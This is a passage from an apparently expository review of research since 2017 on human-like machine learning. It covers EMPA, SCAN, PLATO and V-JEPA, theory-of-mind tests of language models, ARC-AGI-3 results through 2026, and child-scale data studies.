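| Agent57, full training | decades | 541,281 | Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues |

SPR's score falls between the average scores of uninstructed and instructed players in Tessler, Goodman and Frank's five-minute experiment. Kapturowski and colleagues also warned that a two-hour limit leads researchers to choose games where rewards are easy to find. The 26 games leave out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, for example, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended EfficientZero to continuous control, where actions vary by degree.

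### A learner with objects and agents built in

Gershman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the target article, helped build a system on the opposite principle. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). Its input is a list of the objects on the screen, where they are and which of them are touching, rather than pixels.

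EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of classes of objects. Some objects stay still, some move by themselves, and some are agents that chase or avoid others. Things happen when objects touch: one may push, destroy or pick up the other. The game ends when the number of objects of some class reaches zero. EMPA has to learn which of these rules hold in the game it is playing. It treats each possible rulebook θ as a hypothesis, and scores it by how well it predicts the states s that followed its actions a:

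$$P(\theta \mid s, a) \propto P(s \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

A game with ten classes of object has more than 10³⁷ possible rulebooks. EMPA narrows them down by planning to cause contacts it has not yet seen, such as walking its character into an unfamiliar block. It plans by simulating the game with the most probable rulebook.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games simpler than Atari's. They drew every object as a plain coloured block so that players couldn't use its appearance to guess what it did, as they could if a dangerous object looked like a skull. They measured learning efficiency by how many levels a player won and how few steps that took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games, while an improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. In a puzzle game called Bait, EMPA finished all five levels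 in under 1,000 steps. The improved DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the rest.

The comparison with the DQN variant is less informative than it looks because, as Tsividis and colleagues pointed out, people usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when a DQN is still acting at random. The comparison with damaged versions of EMPA is more informative. When EMPA explored at random instead of planning contacts, it failed completely on many games that required a chain of steps, such as fetching a key to open a door.

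EMPA supports claim 1, since a learner with something like intuitive physics and psychology learned about as fast as people. But it has the same weakness as BPL. Its designers had in effect built in the kinds of rule it would encounter, because the 90 games come from the same description language in which EMPA writes its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely, and whether a machine could learn such assumptions from experience alone.

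### The altered goals

None of these papers reports a test of the altered goals in the Frostbite Challenge. Agent57 and MEME have the same difficulty with those goals as the DQN, because their many policies differ only in how they weight novelty against the game's score and future rewards against immediate ones.

EfficientZero is a less clear case. Its model of how one state leads to the next might still be useful under a new goal, but its reward predictions and its policy for choosing actions were trained for the old score and would need to be replaced or retrained.

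EMPA is the most promising on paper, because its planner can in principle search for any outcome that its rulebook can describe. Tsividis and colleagues mentioned goals very like those in the target article and wrote that EMPA "could be extended" to play in these ways. Two of them had helped propose the test five years earlier, but the team had not yet run it on EMPA.

### New combinations of words

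The target article had left language for later work, but Lake soon began using it to test compositionality. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), he and the linguist Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into actions.

Suppose a network learns that "walk" means WALK, that "walk twice" means WALK WALK, and that "run twice" means RUN RUN. It also learns that "jump" means JUMP, but it never sees "jump" in a longer command. The test is then "jump twice". A person who has understood "twice" answers JUMP JUMP, because the word works the same way whatever verb *x* comes before it:

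$$\text{meaning}(x \text{ twice}) = \text{meaning}(x)\;\text{meaning}(x)$$

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read and write sequences one item at a time and were then standard in machine translation. When the commands were split randomly into training and test sets, the networks were almost perfect. They did very badly on the new verb and on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-ups. In one, the networks still did not learn compositionally when researchers rearranged only familiar words, as in "jump around right". In the other, convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their mistakes followed no clear pattern, so they had not fully learned any of the rules either.

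*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) offers a plausible diagnosis. In the training data, "jump" occurs only by itself, and the networks had memorised this accidental pattern along with everything else. The paper's model has a built-in separation between a word's meaning and its role in the sentence, which improved the results substantially. At this stage SCAN looked like good evidence for claim 3.

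Lake and Baroni (2023) then found a remedy that didn't require a new architecture. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they trained a standard network on a changing stream of small compositional tasks. In each task, the network receives a few commands with their correct responses and must then respond to new combinations. Because word meanings change from task to task, memorising them is useless, but it helps to learn the general skill of working out from the examples what each word does and applying it elsewhere. In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that has learned "twice" and can interpret "to tiktok twice" as soon as it encounters the new verb "to tiktok".

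The comparison with people used a similar task, in which participants learned to follow instructions from a few examples. Lake and Baroni considered seven models. Symbolic models applied the rules perfectly but were too rigid to match people, who sometimes depart from them. Other neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the meta-trained network was both systematic and flexible enough. However, it did not reliably generalise in ways it had not practised, and it still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than those in training.

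This result supports the case DeepMind's researchers made for learning-to-learn in 2017, since a standard architecture acquired a version of compositionality through practice. It weakens the target article's suggestion that the right representations might need a different architecture. It offers less support for autonomy, because Lake and Baroni designed the practice tasks to reward compositional thinking, and so put their knowledge into the curriculum instead of the network. The prototypical network's poor results with five alphabets suggest that the supply of practice tasks matters too, and a researcher can generate as many artificial commands as training requires.

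Other researchers have since found the same effect in a different setting. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained on many tasks could work out rules from a few examples and apply them to combinations of colours and animals it had not seen. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together. Learning from examples in the input, without changing the network's connections, is called in-context learning.

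### Objects in video

DeepMind built more structure into a network for intuitive physics, called PLATO (Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects). *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. Two of its designers, Peter Battaglia and Matthew Botvinick, had co-written the 2017 reply that argued for as little hand engineering as possible.

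PLATO learns from video, but it receives each frame already divided into objects. It compresses each object into a short code, tracks which code belongs to which object across frames, and learns from these codes to predict what will happen next. The test comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. For PLATO, a large gap between its prediction and the next frames counts as surprise.

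PLATO's measured surprise was higher for physically impossible events than for possible ones, and versions without the object-based design did worse. This comparison supports the target article's view that objects are a good starting point for learning physics. The psychologist Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial to accompany the paper, told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far." PLATO had to learn how objects behave, but *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* states that the dataset supplied the objects' outlines. PLATO therefore did not have to find those outlines in raw video, which is a large part of the problem.

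## Large pretrained models tested on the ingredients, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a network with 175 billion adjustable connection strengths, trained only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages and books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues, showed that GPT-3 could nevertheless pick up many tasks from its input. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, it would continue with the French for that word. This was in-context learning, since its connection strengths stayed fixed. Earlier meta-learning systems had acquired this ability from practice tasks designed by researchers for that purpose, whereas GPT-3 acquired it from ordinary text, probably because text is full of lists, definitions and repeated formats, which are easier to continue once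 the pattern is clear.

Brown and colleagues also told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and asked it to use the new word in a sentence. It wrote a sensible one about an excited little sister. The networks tested on SCAN in 2017 had failed a similar task with the word "jump". GPT-3 still had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that it was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

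"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" left language for later because children develop intuitive physics and intuitive psychology first. GPT-3 started with language, so claim 3 now depended on whether more training on text would also produce the other ingredients.

### The article's own domains as a test

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) tested five models that handle both images and text on three domains taken from the target article: intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. They showed the models pictures and asked the questions that psychologists had asked people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three smaller open ones, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2.

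In the physics test, people and five models judged whether the real block towers in 100 photographs were stable. The photographs came from the research that produced PhysNet. People were right only 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, Claude 3's small advantage could have been luck, and the other three models did no better than guessing.

In one causal test, models had to say how many blocks in a pictured stack would fall if someone removed a particular block. GPT-4V and Fuyu came fairly close to the human answers. But when asked to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible that block was for the stack's stability, every model except GPT-4V gave the same number for every picture. In another test, GPT-4V answered 100 every time when asked whether the second of two colliding balls would have gone through a gate if the first had not been there.

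The psychology tests were close to the target article's own examples. In one, an astronaut crosses some kinds of terrain and avoids others to reach a care package, and the viewer infers how hard each terrain is for the astronaut to cross and how much each package is worth. The models' answers on this inverse planning task were only weakly related to people's. In the other, a red agent tries to reach a star within ten steps while a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes around, and the viewer judges whether blue is helping or hindering. Individual people's ratings followed the human average with a coefficient of 0.93, while the best model reached 0.19 and Claude 3 was at −0.25.

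Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked whether anyone had built machines that think like people and concluded "No", or "Not quite". That is consistent with the scores, but the scores depend on visual perception as well as understanding. GPT-4V and Claude 3 had trouble even counting the boxes in the helping-and-hindering pictures, which never contained more than three. A model that cannot locate the boxes will fail the question whatever it has learned about agents. The tests also used only still images, and the models are at least two generations behind those of 2026.

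### False beliefs

Written stories avoid the problems models have with vision. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that OpenAI's newest language models could solve false-belief stories, the standard test of theory of mind in children. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and reads the label. To answer that Sam expects chocolate, the reader has to distinguish what Sam believes from what is in the bag.

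Tomer Ullman, one of the target article's four authors, replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made the bag transparent, added that Sam cannot read, or had Sam fill the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. He argued that researchers should start from scepticism and that failures like these should count for more than a good average, because someone who understands why the label misleads Sam also understands why a transparent bag makes the label irrelevant.

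The argument is sound, but it applies to one model at a time. In the study he published in 2024, Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model also gave the right answers to matched stories in which the character was not mistaken. By that stricter rule, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Another group, whose work Schulze Buschoff and colleagues summarise, generated stories from templates and found that GPT-4's inferences followed the human pattern but less reliably. Later in 2024, researchers used a program to search for stories that were difficult for models, and on some of these sets GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time. Because the program selected hard stories, the 9% doesn't estimate GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary ones, but it does show that the weakness Ullman found had not gone away.

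### Physics from video

*Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested newer models on short videos, some of which break a physical rule, such as when an object vanishes behind a screen. Several models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, struggled to beat chance at telling plausible videos from implausible ones, a task on which people had scored 80%. Inside the models, the part that processes images often kept the information needed for the right answer, depending on how hard the task was, but the language part failed to use it. These failures are therefore poor evidence that a network cannot learn physics by watching.

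Another study from 2025 suggests that it can. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that learns from natural video by predicting hidden parts. It predicts its own compressed description of those parts rather than every pixel. The researchers measured its surprise, as DeepMind had done with PLATO, using an established set of paired videos, one possible and one impossible. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time. Unlike PLATO, it did not need to be given the outlines of objects. A version trained on only a week of video still did better than chance.

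This is some of the best evidence against claim 3, because the design is general and a week of video is less than any infant sees. But it covers only simple scenes. Meta released a harder test, IntPhys 2, with more complicated scenes and moving cameras. People scored nearly perfectly, while the video models of mid-2025 scored at or near chance. Meta had trained V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, so a lack of video does not explain the gap.

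### Unfamiliar games

In 2025 Lance Ying and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Gershman, proposed a test closer to the spirit of the Frostbite Challenge. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, they argued that researchers should measure how quickly a learner builds a model of an unfamiliar environment. Old games are unsuitable for this because their rules are widely available online. François Chollet, another co-author, had already started the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites the proposal in its description of ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series.

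ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. With no instructions or stated goal, the player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers used only concepts that infants are thought to grasp: objects, basic geometry, simple physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols. The permitted concepts are nearly the same as the target article's start-up software.

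The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took with the number taken by a typical successful human tester:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the organisers normally stop a run at five times the human's number of actions. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that everybody can.

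In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By autumn scores had risen sharply, though they depended heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, called the provider adapter in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

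| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% for Fable comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, without stating the setup.

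OpenAI had argued for the second kind of setup in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup keeps the comparison between companies fair. That is a good reason to rank models by the standard score, but the adapter seems fairer to me for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

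With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledged that it had been wrong. According to its report, Astra kept notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to happen in which order, in a compressed notation it had made up for the game. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze with guards, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. This is a clear example of what the target article called model building.

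It is less certain how much of the change was in model building. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping as much of the logic as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the real benchmark in March, cleared every level of all five. This suggests that much of the early difficulty lay in seeing the grid and reasoning about space. *ARC-AGI-3* argues the opposite, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers supplied a handcrafted strategy through the same interface, but with the same help it stayed at 0% on another game. Neither result is conclusive, since the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly and the 97.1% came from a single game.

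A bigger worry is that a company could train a model on thousands of similar games, even though the scored ones are private and can't be memorised. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design, because Gemini 3 Deep Think once used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning although its instructions hadn't mentioned it. Skill at still puzzles also doesn't guarantee skill at the games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

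Astra is not efficient in every sense, either. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. Kriegeskorte and Mok made a similar complaint about BPL's computation in 2017. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize pointed out when it declined to call Astra a general intelligence.

### A child's share of data

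Astra needed little experience of each game, but it had already been trained on a vast amount of other data. Children hear or read under 100 million words by their early teens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a 2025 model, on 36 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as much language as a child encounters by that age.

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have trained language models on 100 million words or fewer. The best models learned a good deal of grammar but still scored below people on many tests. Many teams ordered the training text from simple to complex to imitate childhood, but this mostly did not help.

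In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match frames with the words the child was hearing at the time. Shown a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images, did only slightly better.

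Matching nouns to pictures is a modest skill, and the network received its words as transcripts, so it never had to pick them out of speech. Still, Lake had helped to show that a network without built-in concepts of objects or agents could begin to learn words from recordings of a small part of one childhood. No one has recorded a whole childhood, so it is unknown whether a full recording would be enough to learn the rest.

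### Prior knowledge or sheer volume

These results can be read as evidence that pretraining supplies the prior knowledge the target article called for. Cooper had objected in 2017 that nobody had yet given a network broad experience to build on. Companies have since done so on a very large scale, and the resulting models learn some new games in fewer moves than people. On this reading, the article was right that fast learning requires prior knowledge but too pessimistic about how machines could acquire it.

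The other reading is that the volume of training data has replaced human-like learning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's models reason well only in fields where they have absorbed enough knowledge and where training can check their answers automatically, while human reasoning has no such limit. It also reports that models trained only to predict text, without later training and the long chains of reasoning that go with it, still did poorly on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in March 2026. That supports the 2017 paper's firmer claim that scale would not be enough without fundamental innovations. Whether learning to reason at length counts as such an innovation is a matter of judgment, but it did not involve building in knowledge of physics or psychology.

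I think the second reading weakens the idea that these models resemble people more than the idea that they have the ingredients, because a system that can build a model of a game has that ingredient even if it took 36 trillion tokens to learn how.

Tenenbaum has continued to favour explicit structure. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, argues that systems trained on human text and feedback "do not robustly simulate human cognition". It proposes that designers give AI systems explicit models of the world and of the human user, written as probabilistic programs, with language models as one part of the toolkit. It warns that such abilities could be brittle if left to emerge from training. Astra's homemade notation and patrol simulators complicate this argument because they are explicit models that no designer wrote.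 But they are temporary, and users have no guarantee that the next one will be sound. Providing that guarantee was much of the point of the proposal.

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, rejects the picture of AI as an artificial mind. In remarks reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she compares that picture to the legend of the golem and proposes the folk tale of stone soup instead. In the tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. The algorithms are the stone, and people's writing and feedback are the vegetables. In 2026 she was still arguing that children can do things AI cannot, in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. Stone soup describes well where a language model's knowledge comes from, but it fits ARC-AGI-3 less well, because the people whose writing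 trained the models had not written down the rules of those games.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She would borrow methods from the study of babies and animals, which also can't be relied on to describe their own thinking. She gives the example of a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture. A psychologist discovered this by arranging for the questioner not to know the answer. Ullman's transparent bag is the same kind of control, and few of the high scores of 2026 have yet been checked with one.
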